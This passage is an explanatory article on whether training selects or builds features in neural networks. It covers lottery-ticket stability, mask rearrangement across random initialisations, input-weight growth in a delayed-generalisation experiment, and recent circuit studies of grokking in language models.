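4. Subtract the average error of the two copies from the highest error on the line.

They call the network stable from step k if the result is below two percentage points. The table shows how far training had progressed when each network became stable:

| Network | Full network | Pruned subnetwork |
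|---|---|---|
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | At initialisation | At initialisation |
| ResNet-20 (small photographs) | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 (small photographs) | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 16% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 20% | 5.5% |

The pruned subnetworks matched the accuracy of the full networks at about the point where they became stable. Before that point, the starting weights did not determine which solution training would reach, so it is hard to say that the solution was already "present at initialisation" in these networks.

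However, the test can't detect whether two unstable copies have learned the same features in different neurons, which they might have. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, but networks on the straight line between the original and swapped weights can perform very poorly. The experiments also don't rule out a good subnetwork at initialisation that pruning by weight size fails to find, and the proofs about strong lottery tickets suggest that wide networks contain many good subnetworks.

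Rewinding supports the weaker idea that useful structure forms early in training, but in a grokking run, a feature that formed early could still have formed after memorisation. In the 2022 division run, the network fitted its training set in fewer than 1,000 steps, while 5.5 per cent of training would be about 55,000 steps.

### When a full reset works

Stability also depends on the training method. Frankle and colleagues found that ResNet-20 and VGG-16 produced good subnetworks from their initial weights when trained with a lower learning rate or one that increased gradually at the start. Whether a network's random initial weights contain a winning ticket therefore depends partly on how researchers then train it.

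*Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) found that even large networks could be reset to their initial weights and retrained successfully when the training method was stable in the same sense. This removes the objection that tickets at initialisation exist only in small networks. But it also found strong evidence that a ticket simply retrains to the same region of solutions as the full network, and it concludes that nobody could have found these tickets without training the full network first.

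Stable training makes the outcome depend less on chance and more on the starting weights. These weights can determine which features the network ends up with without already containing them, just as a ball's starting position on a slope can determine where it stops. The result of the full reset is therefore compatible with training either selecting existing features or building new ones.

### Using a mask with different starting weights

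A mask usually works less well with new random weights. One explanation is that the original weights contained a rare favourable combination. Another is that the new network would use similar features but in different neurons, so the mask removes the wrong connections.

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. They trained two networks from different random weights and matched each neuron in the first with a neuron in the second that responded similarly to the training images. They pruned the first network to get a mask and rearranged the mask according to the matching. They then returned the second network to an early point in its own training and retrained it with the rearranged mask.

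The table compares this method's test accuracy with that of the original ticket and of the mask without rearrangement. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network and share of weights removed | Weights returned to | Original ticket | Rearranged mask, new weights | Original mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 97% | Initialisation | 93.0% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
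| Widened ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 97% | Pass 25 of 200 | 94.9% | 94.1% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 90% | Pass 25 of 80 | 70.7% | 66.4% | 64.8% |

At pass 25, matching the neurons recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only about a quarter on ImageNet. At initialisation, matching made almost no difference. Adnan and colleagues suggest that the matching was less accurate on ImageNet because they used only a small part of the training set to do it. In wider versions of ResNet-20, neurons were easier to match and the rearranged mask came closer to the original ticket.

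These results are evidence against the idea of a single lucky subnetwork. Two networks with unrelated starting weights can use much the same pattern of connections, provided each role goes to a suitable neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit similarly found that after pruning and retraining, the same kind of pattern often formed on a different neuron. The useful features may be so simple that every random network contains rough versions of them, or training may build similar features from any starting weights.

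The rearranged mask also contains more information than an ordinary one, because the neurons were matched using fully trained versions of both networks. Its weak effect at initialisation suggests that the match between a neuron and its later role is not very useful at that stage. None of these experiments involved a grokking delay. The digit-recognition experiment by Minegishi and colleagues did, but it used a small network.

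### Growing weight on a few pixels

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, produced delayed generalisation on photographs. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes from trucks, using 500 images of aeroplanes and 53 of trucks. They added a small star to the upper left corner of every image, using white for one class and black for the other. The test set had 800 images of each class with the same marks.

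The network reached nearly 100 per cent training accuracy while its test accuracy stayed at roughly 80 per cent. With more training, the first layer put more weight on the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 99.38 per cent. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured the weight on a pixel by summing the squares of the first-layer weights attached to it. They propose that this sum grows in proportion to how strongly the output responds to small changes in the pixel, averaged over the training images. A pixel that influences the output would then gain weight, much as inputs do in the linear model with squared coefficients.

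This is selection of inputs, since the star's pixels were available from the start and the network learned to rely on them more than on the rest. The experiment does not show that any hidden neuron already detected the star, so training may have built the internal features during the delay.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also applied the idea to lottery tickets. They trained networks to recognise attributes of faces, kept only the 2 per cent of input values with the most weight, and trained new networks on what remained. Accuracy rose consistently. Unlike winning tickets, these networks started from new random weights, so the improvement came from which parts of the image were kept. The same process even works in kernel machines, which have no hidden neurons to select. Radhakrishnan and colleagues improved these by repeatedly fitting them and giving more weight to the influential inputs.

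The photographs were real, but the rule that the network finally learned was as artificial as modular addition. A classifier that relies on the star would be useless on unmarked photographs. In a separate experiment without added marks, a network detected lipstick with 90.79 per cent accuracy but relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing the lips in the test images with one person's lips lowered its accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, and replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22. Training can select inputs that predict the label but aren't the ones people would consider relevant.

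### Circuits in language models

Most of the recent work on transformers and language models is about when a circuit appears or changes. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that combine two facts, such as "When was Barack's wife born?" The researchers generated 40,000 artificial facts and trained transformers on all of them, but kept 5 per cent of them out of the two-fact training questions and used those in the test questions. The transformers applied the same layers repeatedly, so that the stored facts were available for both steps of the question.

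They decoded each layer's internal state to see whether the intermediate answer appeared, here the name of Barack's wife. In an ordinary grokking run, the network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the intermediate answers for the held-back facts. Its final answers became reliable only after a million steps.

He, Zhang and colleagues then added training questions that combined each held-back fact with an ordinary one. Within 300,000 steps, every correct answer to a test question went through the right intermediate answer. They conclude that the network forms a general path early for the facts it is trained to combine, and that grokking gradually connects the other facts to it, which would account for most of the delay. But the added questions also gave the network more data about the held-back facts, and more data shortens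 the delay in arithmetic too. Finding the same intermediate answer doesn't show that two networks use the same features.

A late rise in accuracy can also occur without this path. When the added questions used the held-back facts only in the second step, test accuracy still rose late, but the correct intermediate answers did not appear. Even networks that had formed the path could use a new fact immediately only in the first step of a question, not in the second.

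Three other studies measured different changes in language models:

- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) examines rules that a model learns early in pretraining and loses later in the same run, although the data still contain evidence for them. Whether a rule survives depends partly on how often the data support it. In the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues, by contrast, the network forgot after they had removed training examples.
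- *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) tracked circuits while models that had already been through pretraining learned new concepts. The circuits became more densely connected during the first one and a half passes through the data and levelled off after about five. A shrinking subnetwork would show the opposite trend.
- *Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* links grokking in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to circuits becoming more stable across related tasks. It links forgetting to the reverse.

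None of these four studies tests selection. A test would have to identify the parts of a circuit, check what they computed before they became influential, and change them to see whether this speeds up or delays learning. The closest evidence comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which finds that the set of neurons with the most influence on grammatical agreement shrinks. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would building a large circuit and then trimming it.
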